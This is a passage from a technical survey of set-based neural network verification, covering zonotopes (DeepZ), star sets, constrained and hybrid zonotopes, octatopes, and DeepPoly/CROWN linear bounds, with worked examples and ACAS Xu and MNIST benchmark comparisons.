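If a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, DeepZ multiplies the neuron's coordinate by λ in the centre and in every vector, adds μ to that coordinate of the centre, and appends one new vector with μ in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. It leaves the coordinate unchanged if the input is always positive and sets it to 0 if the input is never positive.

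The parallelogram has area −ul, exactly twice that of the triangle. It also contains points with negative values of y, which a ReLU never produces. Minimising the area for each neuron separately does not minimise the volume of the whole zonotope, but Singh and colleagues consider minimising the volume too computationally demanding. They handle sigmoid and tanh similarly, using the smaller of the slopes at l and u.

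In the small network, both neurons range from −2 to 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. With new coefficients β3 and β4, the outputs become

y1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + β3/2,
y2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + β4/2.

In the sum, x2 cancels:

y1 + y2 = 1 + x1 + β3/2 + β4/2 ≤ 3.

This improves on the interval bound of 4, because the shared coefficients encode that z1 and z2 cannot both be large. It still does not prove the limit of 2.5, although the true maximum is 2. The zonotope is tighter than the interval box in the one direction that matters for this property, but it has a larger area. It is an octagon with area 7, while the box has area 4 and the exact triangle has area 2. Each output ranges from −1 to 2 in the zonotope but only from 0 to 2 in the box.

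### Results from 2018

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each data set. The networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs. The residual network has connections that skip layers.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Verified | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
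| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |

These networks are far too large for vertex methods. However, the training matters as much as the verifier. A fully connected network with 3,010 neurons, trained against attacks of size 0.3, reached 95% only at ε = 0.04. On a network with 610 neurons, DeepZ was exactly as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 was slower and much less precise than both. Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepZ also accounts for rounding by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding its ends outwards.

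### Growth and order reduction

Every unstable neuron adds a vector, and later layers must transform all the vectors that earlier layers added. An ACAS Xu network starts with five vectors and can end with 305. The largest network in the table could reach 89,284. The times in the table rise with ε because a larger input set makes more neurons unstable, and the time for each relaxation grows in proportion to the number of vectors.

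Order reduction lowers a zonotope's order, the number of vectors per dimension (q/d), by replacing some of the vectors with a box that encloses their sum. In coordinate k, the sum of β1g1, …, βpgp cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the vectors' kth entries. Therefore d vectors, one along each axis and each long enough to cover the sum in its coordinate, can replace the p vectors. The new zonotope contains the old one, so the analysis remains sound.

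Shortening the generator list loses the dependence between neurons. The output zonotope of the small network has the generators (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, −1/2), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). Replacing all four with a box leaves (3/2, 0) and (0, 3/2), and the bound on y1 + y2 rises from 3 to 4. This halves the list, but the bound is no better than with intervals.

Choosing the vectors more carefully can lose less precision. According to *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026), Michel Talagrand showed that about d log d vectors are enough to approximate any zonotope up to a constant factor, however many vectors it has. Michael Cohen and Richard Peng later found an efficient way to compute them. A recent result reduces the number to a constant multiple of d, but does not yet come with a polynomial-time algorithm. A constant factor is still a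 substantial loss for a verifier, because to remain sound it must enlarge the approximation until it contains the original set. If it does this after several layers, the factors multiply.

### Refinement and training with zonotopes

If the bound is too loose, the coefficients can show which inputs to examine again. In the small network, β3/2 + β4/2 is at most 1, so y1 + y2 can exceed 2.5 only if 1 + x1 + 1 > 2.5, that is, if x1 > 0.5. The rest of the square is already safe. On the strip 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, both neurons range from −0.5 to 2, which gives λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2. The bound becomes

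y1 + y2 = 1.6x1 + 0.4 + 0.2(β3 + β4) ≤ 2.4,

and a single refinement proves the property. Order reduction can prevent this step, because the vectors of the enclosing box have new coefficients with no link to the inputs.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use the same idea while training a network. A barrier certificate is a function B that proves that a moving system, such as a robot, never enters an unsafe state. It must satisfy three conditions:

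- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- B decreases along the system's motion wherever B = 0.

A system that starts at B ≤ 0 can then never cross to B > 0. Earlier methods trained a network to serve as B on sample states, verified it separately, and retrained it if verification failed. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead pass zonotopes of states through the network during training. The loss penalises the lower bound of B on the unsafe states if it is not positive, and the upper bound on the initial states if it is positive. A third term does the same for the rate of change of B where B = 0. All these bounds are sound, so a total loss of zero proves that the system is safe.

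The third condition is the most complicated because the states with B = 0 change whenever the weights change. For a zonotope of states, the output B is a constant plus a linear function of the input coefficients, plus new terms whose total size is at most ρ. B can be zero only where the first two parts add up to between −ρ and ρ. This gives two linear inequalities on the input coefficients, and the method discards every state that violates them. It then splits what is left and repeats. In an illustrated example, four rounds reduce the whole state space to a thin band of zonotopes around the curve B = 0.

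### Is one zonotope inside another?

If inequalities describe the safe set, evaluating the output zonotope's support function once per inequality shows whether the zonotope lies inside the set. Checking containment is much harder if the outer set is also a zonotope, as it can be when proving that a system never leaves a given region.

Checking whether a zonotope contains a single point p takes one linear program, which finds coefficients with p = c + β1g1 + … + βqgq that make the largest |βi| as small as possible. The point belongs to the zonotope if the resulting value is at most 1. This value measures how far out p lies and is a convex function of p. Checking whether the zonotope contains another zonotope requires the maximum of this value over the inner one, which occurs at a vertex. Another method compares the support functions of the two zonotopes in the direction of every facet of the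 outer one. A zonotope with 40 generators in 20 dimensions can have about 550 billion vertices and 263 billion facets.

Kulmburg and Althoff proved that the problem is coNP-complete, even if the inner zonotope is a cube. They start from the hard problem of finding the largest cube inside a stretched cross-polytope, the convex hull of 2n points ±v1, …, ±vn with linearly independent vi. This hull is generally not a zonotope, but it appears as a slice of one. They give each point an extra coordinate with the same small value α and take all sums of the resulting vectors with coefficients between 0 and 1. At height α, the coefficients must sum to 1, so the slice consists of the weighted averages of the original points, which is their hull. If α is small enough, the largest cube centred in the zonotope touches its boundary at or below this slice, where every slice is a scaled copy of the hull.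 Computing the size of that cube would therefore solve the cross-polytope problem.

*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* offers a one-sided test. Let the columns of G1 and G2 be the vectors of the inner and outer zonotopes, and c1 and c2 their centres. A linear program looks for a matrix Γ and a vector γ with

G1 = G2Γ and c1 − c2 = G2γ,

such that the absolute values in each row of Γ and γ together sum to at most 1. Every inner point c1 + G1β then equals c2 + G2(γ + Γβ), and all the coefficients in γ + Γβ lie between −1 and 1, so the inner zonotope is contained in the outer one. The test can miss true containments because it requires the outer coefficients to depend linearly on the inner ones. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, call it surprisingly accurate in practice and prove a guarantee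 on its accuracy.

Eisenbrand and colleagues give a randomised algorithm with a better guarantee in terms of the dimension. It either finds a point of the inner zonotope outside the outer set or reports that the inner zonotope would fit if the outer set were larger by a factor proportional to √(d / log d). Up to a constant, no polynomial-time algorithm that only tests whether points belong to the outer set can achieve a better factor. This report can be wrong with a small probability, so a sound verifier cannot treat it as a proof. The algorithm is better suited to finding counterexamples, as are the stochastic tests that Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff propose in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*.

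### Containment as a question about ReLU networks

The hardness of containment is closely connected to that of verification. The function max(0, w · x) is the support function of the segment from 0 to w, since the dot product of x with a point on the segment is largest at one of the ends. Adding support functions corresponds to taking the Minkowski sum of the sets. A network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output therefore computes the support function of one zonotope, Z+, minus that of another, Z−. Neurons with positive output weights supply the segments of Z+, and those with negative weights supply the segments of Z−. The output is positive for some input exactly when Z+ extends further than Z− in some direction, that is, when Z+ is not contained in Z−.

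For example, consider whether

max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 2max(0, x1) + |x2|

holds for all inputs. The left side corresponds to the diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The right side corresponds to the rectangle from 0 to 2 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1 in the second. The rectangle contains the diamond, so the inequality always holds. For any one input x, comparing the two support functions takes a few additions. The difficulty is that containment requires the comparison to succeed for every x.

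Enumerating the vertices of the inner zonotope decides containment in about q^(d−1) steps. This is polynomial if d is fixed, but the exponent grows with d. In *Open Problem*, Vincent Froese and others (2025) asked whether an algorithm could run in time f(d) times a fixed power of the input length. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) showed that deciding whether containment fails is W[1]-hard in the dimension, so no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

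The proof turns a graph problem into a network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that an edge joins every two of them. The network has one input per colour, and each node has its own integer. Three ReLUs produce a narrow spike:

max(0, 8t + 1) − max(0, 16t) + max(0, 8t − 1)

equals 1 at t = 0 and 0 outside −1/8 < t < 1/8. One such spike for each node rewards an input that equals the node's integer. A similar, wider spike for each edge rewards two inputs whose sum equals the sum of the integers at its ends. The construction uses integers for which all these sums differ, so a sum identifies the edge. The output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable choice of nodes exists, and otherwise stays at least 1 lower. A fast method for networks with few inputs would therefore find small groups of mutually connected nodes quickly, which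 complexity theorists consider impossible.

For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, going through all affine pieces takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Froese and colleagues show that this is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. Even with a single input, verification is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Trained networks can be much easier to verify than these worst-case bounds. For ACAS Xu, the formula gives 50^30 (about 10^51) steps, yet exact methods finish on many of its networks.

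### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes add vectors whose coefficients are products of other coefficients, such as β1β2 or β1². These sets can be curved and non-convex. The points (β, β²), for example, form part of a parabola. They can also describe sets without a centre of symmetry, and Kochdumper and Althoff proved that every polytope can be written in this form. The exact output triangle of the small network, which no ordinary zonotope can represent, consists of the points

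(1/2, 1/2) + β1(1/2, 1/2) + β2(−1/2, 1/2) + β1β2(−1/2, 1/2).

The two coordinates sum to 1 + β1, so the bound on y1 + y2 is exactly 2. Affine maps are still simple, since they act on the centre and the vectors. However, bounding a linear function now means maximising a polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard in general. A tool can instead treat each product as an independent coefficient, which restores the simple support function but encloses the set in an ordinary zonotope.

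## Star sets and constrained zonotopes: generators with constrained coefficients

Star sets and constrained zonotopes keep the centre and the fixed vectors of a zonotope, but add linear conditions on the coefficients, so they can represent the pieces that a cut leaves behind. A star set consists of all points

x = c + Vα with Cα ≤ d,

where the columns of V are the fixed vectors, α lists their coefficients, and d is a vector of constants (not the dimension, as elsewhere). A constrained zonotope consists of all points

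x = c + Gβ with −1 ≤ βi ≤ 1 for every i, and Aβ = b.

Star sets come from the analysis of large linear systems. Scott and others introduced constrained zonotopes in a 2016 paper, according to *Shared Situational Awareness using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (Narri, Glunt and colleagues, 2025).

### How they express any polytope

A polytope Ax ≤ b is a star set with c = 0, the identity matrix as V, and A as C. A polytope given by its vertices is also a star set, with the vertices as the columns of V and their weights as the coefficients. A zonotope is a star set with the constraints −1 ≤ αi ≤ 1. A verifier can therefore start from whichever description is shortest.

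To write a polytope as a constrained zonotope, start with a box around it and impose the inequalities one at a time. Suppose that a · x is at least m everywhere on the box. The cut a · x ≤ g then becomes the equation

a · x = (g + m)/2 + βnew(g − m)/2.

As βnew moves from −1 to 1, the right-hand side moves from m to g, so the equation allows exactly the values the cut allows. *Motion Planning with Metric Temporal Logic Using Reachability Analysis and Hybrid Zonotopes* (Thompson, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind, which adds one coefficient and one equation per inequality. For the exact output triangle of the small network, we can start with the box y1 = 1 + β1, y2 = 1 + β2. The sum y1 + y2 is at least 0 on this box, so the cut y1 + y2 ≤ 2 becomes y1 + y2 = 1 + β3, or β1 + β2 − β3 = −1.

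In both forms, the set is the projection onto x of the polyhedron of pairs (x, α) that satisfy the conditions. Star sets and constrained zonotopes keep the coefficients α instead of eliminating them, just as the short description of the cross-polytope keeps its extra variables.

### Operations on the two parts

An affine layer z = Wx + s turns c + Vα into (Wc + s) + (WV)α, for any matrix W. Only the centre and the vectors change. A cut h · x ≤ g becomes

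(Vᵀh) · α ≤ g − h · c,

which is one new row of C. As Liu and colleagues point out, the two kinds of step in a ReLU layer therefore act on different parts of a star set: the affine map leaves the constraints alone, and the sign conditions leave the vectors alone.

The diamond, for example, has centre (0, 0), vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the constraints −1 ≤ α1, α2 ≤ 1. Cutting it with z2 ≤ 1.2 adds the constraint α1 − α2 ≤ 1.2. The double description method had to compute two new corners for the same cut.

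Operations that are NP-hard in one of the ordinary descriptions also become short:

- For a Minkowski sum, add the centres and put the vectors and constraints of both sets side by side.
- For an intersection, keep the constraints of both sets and add the equations c1 + V1α1 = c2 + V2α2.
- For the convex hull of two bounded, non-empty sets, use the earlier formula with the weight λ, and leave its extra variables in place.

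Maximizing a linear function a · x over a star set takes one linear program, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values. The maximum is a · c plus the largest value of (Vᵀa) · α subject to Cα ≤ d. Checking whether a star set is empty also takes one linear program, which involves only C and d because the set is empty exactly when no α satisfies Cα ≤ d.

### What stays hard

Checking that a star set lies inside a safe set given by inequalities takes one linear program per inequality. Checking that it lies inside another star set is coNP-hard, because the inner set may be given by inequalities and the outer one by vertices, a case that Freund and Orlin showed to be hard.

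Listing the vertices can still take exponential time. Narri and colleagues faced this problem in a system that combines reports from several sensors about a pedestrian hidden from a car. They measure their confidence in a sensor by comparing the volume of the predicted set with the volume that remains after a new measurement, and compute both volumes from the vertices. The number of vectors also tends to grow at every time step, because each measurement adds an intersection.

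Redundancy is also harder to recognise, because very different star sets can describe the same points. For example, if every vector in V is zero, the set is a single point however many constraints C contains. Each constraint may still restrict α, in which case the usual test with linear programs would keep it.

### The exact algorithm for a ReLU layer

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, process a layer one neuron at a time:

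1. Apply the affine map to the centre and the vectors.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of the neuron's input zi, with two linear programs.
3. If zi is never negative, change nothing. If it is never positive, set entry i of c and row i of V to 0.
4. Otherwise, make two copies of the star set. Add zi ≥ 0 to one copy and zi ≤ 0 to the other, then set coordinate i to 0 in the second copy.
5. Continue with every resulting star set separately.

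Setting a coordinate to 0 here only zeroes a row of V, whereas the constraint description required a projection. The set keeps the sign condition because the algorithm has already written it in terms of α. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) builds on a formal version of this step.

In the small network, α1 and α2 are simply the inputs x1 and x2. Both neurons range from −2 to 2, and the two splits produce four star sets:

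| Constraints added to the square | Output (y1, y2) | Largest y1 + y2 |
|---|---|---|
| α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | (α1 + α2, α1 − α2) | 2 |
| α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (α1 + α2, 0) | 2 |
| α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | (0, α1 − α2) | 2 |
| α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The exact bound is therefore 2. The last star set is a single point, but its constraints still describe a triangle of inputs.

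Splitting can also create empty sets. For example, if an input x1 lies between −1 and 1, two neurons with inputs x1 and x1 − 0.5 are both unstable over the whole interval. But on the piece x1 ≤ 0, the second neuron is always inactive, so cutting this piece with x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0 gives an empty set. The pseudocode by Tran and colleagues can produce such sets because it computes the ranges once per layer, before any splits. Detecting each empty set takes another linear program, and later neurons may split any that stay in the list. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) avoids them by checking each neuron's sign on the current piece just before the cut.

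In the worst case, N neurons produce 2^N star sets, but each linear program stays small because the number of coefficients never grows and each split adds one inequality. For an ACAS Xu network, each program has five variables and at most 310 inequalities, plus those that define the unsafe set.

Because the coefficients still represent the network's inputs, the exact method also finds every counterexample. Adding the unsafe condition to a final star set gives constraints on α, and the inputs that satisfy them are exactly the ones that violate the property. If the limit on y1 + y2 were 1.9, the first star set in the table would give all inputs with x1 > 0.95 and |x2| ≤ x1. On one ACAS Xu network that violates a property, Tran and colleagues found 421 star sets, of which 60 reached the unsafe region, and assembled all the counterexamples in about a second.

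Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2023), in *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks*, give two reasons why the speed of exact computation matters even to people who prefer approximate methods. First, an approximate method that keeps splitting cases ends up doing nearly the same work as an exact one. Second, when a network controls a machine, approximation errors accumulate over many control cycles, so the approximate output set quickly becomes too large to be useful.

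### The approximate algorithm

The approximate algorithm keeps a single star set. For each unstable neuron with range l to u, it introduces a new coefficient αnew that stands for the output y, and constrains it to the triangle around the ReLU's graph:

αnew ≥ 0, αnew ≥ zi, αnew ≤ u(zi − l)/(u − l).

Each condition is linear in the coefficients, since zi is an entry of c + Vα. The algorithm then sets entry i of c and row i of V to 0, and adds a new vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. (The pseudocode contains a misprint in the constant of the last inequality, although the text gives the formula correctly. With the printed constant, the constraints for either neuron of the small network have no solution, so a program that copied it would "prove" any property.)

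In the small network, the last inequality gives α3 ≤ (α1 + α2)/2 + 1 and α4 ≤ (α1 − α2)/2 + 1 for the two outputs. Adding them yields

y1 + y2 = α3 + α4 ≤ α1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The network's inputs allow α1 = 1, and then α3 = α4 = 1.5 satisfies all the constraints, so the bound is exactly 3. This is no better than the zonotope's bound, because the upper edge of DeepZ's parallelogram lies on the same line as the upper edge of the triangle. The star set is tighter in other directions. Its outputs form the pentagon 0 ≤ y1, y2 ≤ 2 with y1 + y2 ≤ 3, which contains no negative values and has area 3.5, half that of the zonotope's octagon.

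This time the linear programs grow by one variable and three inequalities per unstable neuron. For an ACAS Xu network, the final program can have 305 variables and 910 inequalities, and computing the ranges of neurons in later layers requires solving programs nearly that large.

For convolutional networks, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) uses images as the centre and vectors of the star set. It describes identifying the pixels that need a split as a crucial step, and computes exact ranges only for pixels where a split may occur. The algorithms are part of NNV, a MATLAB toolbox. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, report that ImageStars can analyse the robustness of VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, still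 describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks. NNV also offers a "relaxed" star method, with a parameter that sets how far its result may exceed that of the approximate method.

### Stars against polytopes and zonotopes

Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 ACAS Xu cases, in all of which the property holds:

| Method | Proved | Seconds per finished case |
|---|---|---|
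| Polytopes, 90 cores | 10 | 233 to 2,759 |
| Exact stars, 90 cores | 17 | 6 to 1,481 |
| Reluplex | 17 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Approximate stars, 1 core | 14 | 5.5 to 13.8 |
| DeepPoly, 1 core | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Zonotopes, 1 core | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

The comparison with polytopes is the most informative because both methods split at the same neurons and ran on the same 90 cores. Star sets were 36 to 80 times as fast on the ten cases that polytopes finished, and polytopes exceeded the one-hour limit on the other seven. Much of the reported 19-fold advantage over Reluplex comes from the extra cores. On one network, exact stars took 790 seconds on a single core and Reluplex took 653, but exact stars took only 80 seconds on ten cores.

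The timing for DeepPoly is weak evidence about the original tool's speed, because Tran and colleagues reimplemented DeepPoly in NNV. They attribute the extra time over zonotopes to the optimisation problems their version solves to find the neurons' ranges.

They also measured the largest change per pixel at which each method could prove that a network classifies a picture of the digit 1 correctly. On a network with two hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, the largest change was 0.0089 for approximate stars, 0.0084 for DeepPoly and 0.0072 for zonotopes. The three methods gave equal results on two networks with a single hidden layer. The exact method proved a larger value than the others on the smallest network, which had 140 neurons, but on the larger networks it ran out of memory or took more than an hour.

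The *NNV* paper tests properties 3 and 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each property holds on 42 of them. The approximate star method proved 29 of these cases for property 3 and 32 for property 4, while zonotopes proved 2 and 1. For DeepPoly on property 3, the text reports 19 proofs but the table lists only 10. The exact method settled every case, taking 1,371 seconds for property 3 and 470 for property 4, more than 20 times as fast as Reluplex. ReluVal, which repeatedly divides the input box and bounds each part with intervals, also settled every case, in only 416 and 27 seconds. With five inputs, dividing the box is an efficient alternative to dividing the activation patterns.

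NNV can also analyse a network together with the machine it controls. In one test, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car following another that suddenly brakes. If a linear model describes the cars, the same coefficients appear in the car's state and in the network's command, so the star set preserves the relationship between them. The analysis found the system safe only if the leading car was initially travelling at about 27 metres per second or more. With a small friction term added to the model, every tested case was unsafe.

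### Fewer linear programs

The exact method's running time goes mostly into solving linear programs to find the neurons' ranges. Many of these programs are unnecessary, because a rough bound shows that the neuron cannot change sign. NNV computes such a bound from each coefficient's separate range, ignoring the other constraints.

The tool nnenum carries a zonotope along with each star set for the same purpose. If the zonotope shows that a neuron's input is always positive or always negative, the same holds on the smaller star set, and nnenum skips the linear program. With this and other improvements, Bak, Tran and colleagues verified all 180 combinations of properties 1 to 4 with the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. The original method worked through whole layers first. Following one piece to the output before starting the next finds violations earlier, and this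 change alone increased the number of combinations finished within ten minutes from about 90 to 120.

Later versions of nnenum combine exact stars with faster approximations. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists approximate stars, parallel splitting and three types of zonotopes. By the time of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the tool also had linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's.

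The accompanying zonotope becomes less useful after a cut, since it cannot represent the new constraint. One can either ignore the cut or solve linear programs to shrink the range of each coefficient. On the first star set of the small network, where α1 ≥ |α2|, shrinking raises the lower limit of α1 from −1 to 0 but leaves the range of α2 unchanged. The resulting box of coefficients still contains points that violate the constraints, such as α = (0, 1).

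### Hexatopes and octatopes

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, study sets between zonotopes and general star sets. A hexatope is a star set whose constraints all have the form αi − αj ≤ b. An octatope also allows sums, so its constraints have the form ±αi ± αj ≤ b or ±αi ≤ b. The conditions α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and α1 − α2 ≥ 0 have this form because the weights in the example are all 1 or −1, so an octatope can represent each of the four pieces of the small network exactly. In general, a ReLU's sign condition has other coefficients.

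The restriction makes it possible to compute bounds by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the lowest-cost way to send goods through a network of one-way routes. Each coefficient becomes a place, and one extra place stands for the constant 0. The constraint αi − αj ≤ b becomes a route from j to i with cost b per unit. To maximise w · α, place i must receive wi units (or send |wi| units if wi is negative).

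For example, maximise α1 + α2 subject to

α1 ≤ 1, α2 ≤ 2, α2 − α1 ≤ 0.5.

Places 1 and 2 each need one unit from place 0. Sending a unit to place 1 costs 1. Sending one to place 2 costs 2 directly but 1.5 through place 1. The minimum total cost is 2.5, which equals the maximum of α1 + α2, reached at α = (1, 1.5). The flow proves this bound because the number of units sent along each route is the number of times to add the corresponding constraint. Adding α1 ≤ 1 twice and α2 − α1 ≤ 0.5 once gives α1 + α2 ≤ 2.5.

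Octatopes need one more step, which replaces each coefficient α with two variables, α⁺ and α⁻, such that α = (α⁺ − α⁻)/2. The constraint αi + αj ≤ b then becomes two constraints on differences, αi⁺ − αj⁻ ≤ b and αj⁺ − αi⁻ ≤ b. This gives a flow problem with twice as many nodes. Some algorithms solve flow problems in a number of steps that depends on the size of the flow network but not on the size of the numbers. No such algorithm was known for general linear programs when the paper appeared.

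Replacing the zonotope in nnenum's method with octatopes requires enclosing every cut piece in a new octatope, and finding its constants again requires solving linear programs. The table shows the counts for property 3 on one ACAS Xu network.

| Set carried along with the star | Programs for ranges | Programs for shrinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, cuts ignored | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
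| Zonotope, shrunk | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

No accompanying set could reduce the number of programs for ranges below 1,886, because in that many cases the neuron really can take both signs. Octatopes come close to this limit, but they need more programs in total than stars alone in all seven cases that the paper reports. The zonotope that ignores the cuts has the lowest total in all seven.

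The flow problems were not faster to solve in practice either. The commercial solver Gurobi took an average of 0.17 milliseconds per bound, solving each problem as an ordinary linear program. A flow algorithm from a Python library took about 1.9 milliseconds and failed in about 0.65% of cases because of numerical problems. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no overall speed-up yet. A better flow solver would shorten the solving time but would not reduce the number of programs needed for shrinking.

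### Hybrid zonotopes

The exact star method can end with thousands of separate sets, which a hybrid zonotope can hold in one object. Thompson and colleagues note that hybrid zonotopes can represent any union of polytopes. Some of a hybrid zonotope's coefficients are binary, restricted to −1 or 1, and each choice of their values leaves an ordinary constrained zonotope. Some choices may leave the equations with no solution and so add nothing to the set, as in an example from *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025), which also extends the idea to curved pieces.

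For an unstable ReLU, one binary choice is enough. Write the neuron's input as z = p − n and its output as y = p, with p between 0 and u and n between 0 and −l. Let t be 0 or 1, which is equivalent to −1 or 1 after rescaling, and require

p ≤ ut and n ≤ −l(1 − t).

If t = 1, then n = 0 and the neuron is active. If t = 0, then p = 0 and it is inactive. Two slack coefficients turn the two inequalities into equations, and a third equation relates z to the previous layer. Each unstable neuron therefore adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations. Zhang and Xu (2026) report the same numbers for their construction in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*. If t may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe exactly the triangle relaxation.

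The size of the description thus grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. For an ACAS Xu network with all 300 neurons unstable, it would have 1,205 continuous coefficients, 300 binary ones and 900 equations. But the splitting is only postponed, because computing bounds and checking emptiness now require solving mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must take one of two values. This can take exponential time in the number of binary coefficients. Solvers use branch and bound, so they can discard many activation patterns at once when a relaxation is tight enough. The exact star method must go through every pattern that occurs, but can then reuse the results for other properties of the same outputs.

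Zhang and Xu also avoid solving mixed-integer programs while building the set. Finding a neuron's exact range would take two such programs, so they use CROWN, a fast method based on linear bounds, to find a somewhat larger range. The final set is still exact because a ReLU's output for a given input doesn't depend on the assumed range. A loose range can make a stable neuron appear unstable, but this only makes the description longer.

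Zhang and Xu apply the method to recurrent networks, in which a layer receives its own previous values along with the output of the layer before it. Treating these as two independent sets would combine values that never occur together, so they make both sets share the coefficients of the starting state. They also keep each starting state paired with the state it leads to after t steps. Restricting the starting states gives the states that the system can reach from them, and restricting the final states to a chosen target gives every starting state that leads to it.

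Fixing the number of binary coefficients in advance limits the size of the search. Zhang and Xu rank all unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, −lu/2, represent those with the largest areas exactly, and relax the others. Raising the limit can never make the set larger, but it does not always improve a particular bound. In the small network, both triangles have area 2. The bound on y1 + y2 is 3 with either zero or one binary coefficient, and falls to 2 only with both. If only the first neuron is exact, the input (1, 1) gives y1 = 2, and the second triangle still allows y2 = 1, although the true value is 0.

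## Constraint-only analysis with a few inequalities per neuron

DeepPoly and CROWN store two linear inequalities for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, along with the range of values the neuron can take. They store no generating points or vectors. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. The two methods treat ReLUs almost identically.

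In a network with n neurons, the 2n inequalities describe a polyhedron with one coordinate per neuron. The set of possible outputs is a projection of this polyhedron, and writing down that projection could take exponentially many inequalities. Both methods avoid computing it by working out only the bounds they need, one linear function at a time.

### From a triangle to two lines

Suppose that the input z of a neuron ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. The graph of the ReLU bends upwards, so it never rises above the straight line between its end points (l, 0) and (u, u), and it never falls below the lines y = 0 and y = z. This gives the triangle relaxation:

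y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No smaller convex set contains the graph, because all three corners of the triangle lie on it.

The difficulty is that there are two lower bounds. An expression that needs a lower bound for each of p unstable neurons could use either one at every neuron, which gives up to 2^p different results. DeepPoly and CROWN therefore keep a single lower bound, y ≥ λz. It is valid for every slope λ from 0 to 1, because it is a weighted average of the other two. The area between this line and the upper line is

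(u − l)(u − λ(u + l))/2.

The area changes linearly with λ, so it is smallest at 0 or 1. DeepPoly and CROWN both choose λ = 1 if u > −l and λ = 0 if u < −l. DeepZ's parallelogram never has a smaller area than the region they choose. If u = −l, the areas are all equal, and DeepPoly takes λ = 0 while CROWN takes λ = 1.

Other activation functions need only a different pair of lines. For sigmoid and tanh, CROWN uses tangents to the curve and straight lines between its end points.

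### Back-substitution

To find an upper bound on a linear function of a layer's outputs, both methods work backwards through the network:

1. Look at the coefficient of each output y. If it is positive, replace y by its upper bound. If it is negative, replace y by its lower bound.
2. The result is a linear function of the layer's inputs z. Substitute z = Wy′ + b, where y′ lists the outputs of the previous layer.
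3. Repeat both steps until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of the remaining function on the set of allowed inputs.

In the small network, both neurons range from −2 to 2, so their upper bounds are z1/2 + 1 and z2/2 + 1. Back-substitution gives

y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

whereas adding the largest values of y1 and y2 gives 4. Singh and colleagues point out that one can also stop at any layer and use the ranges stored there, which is faster but less precise.

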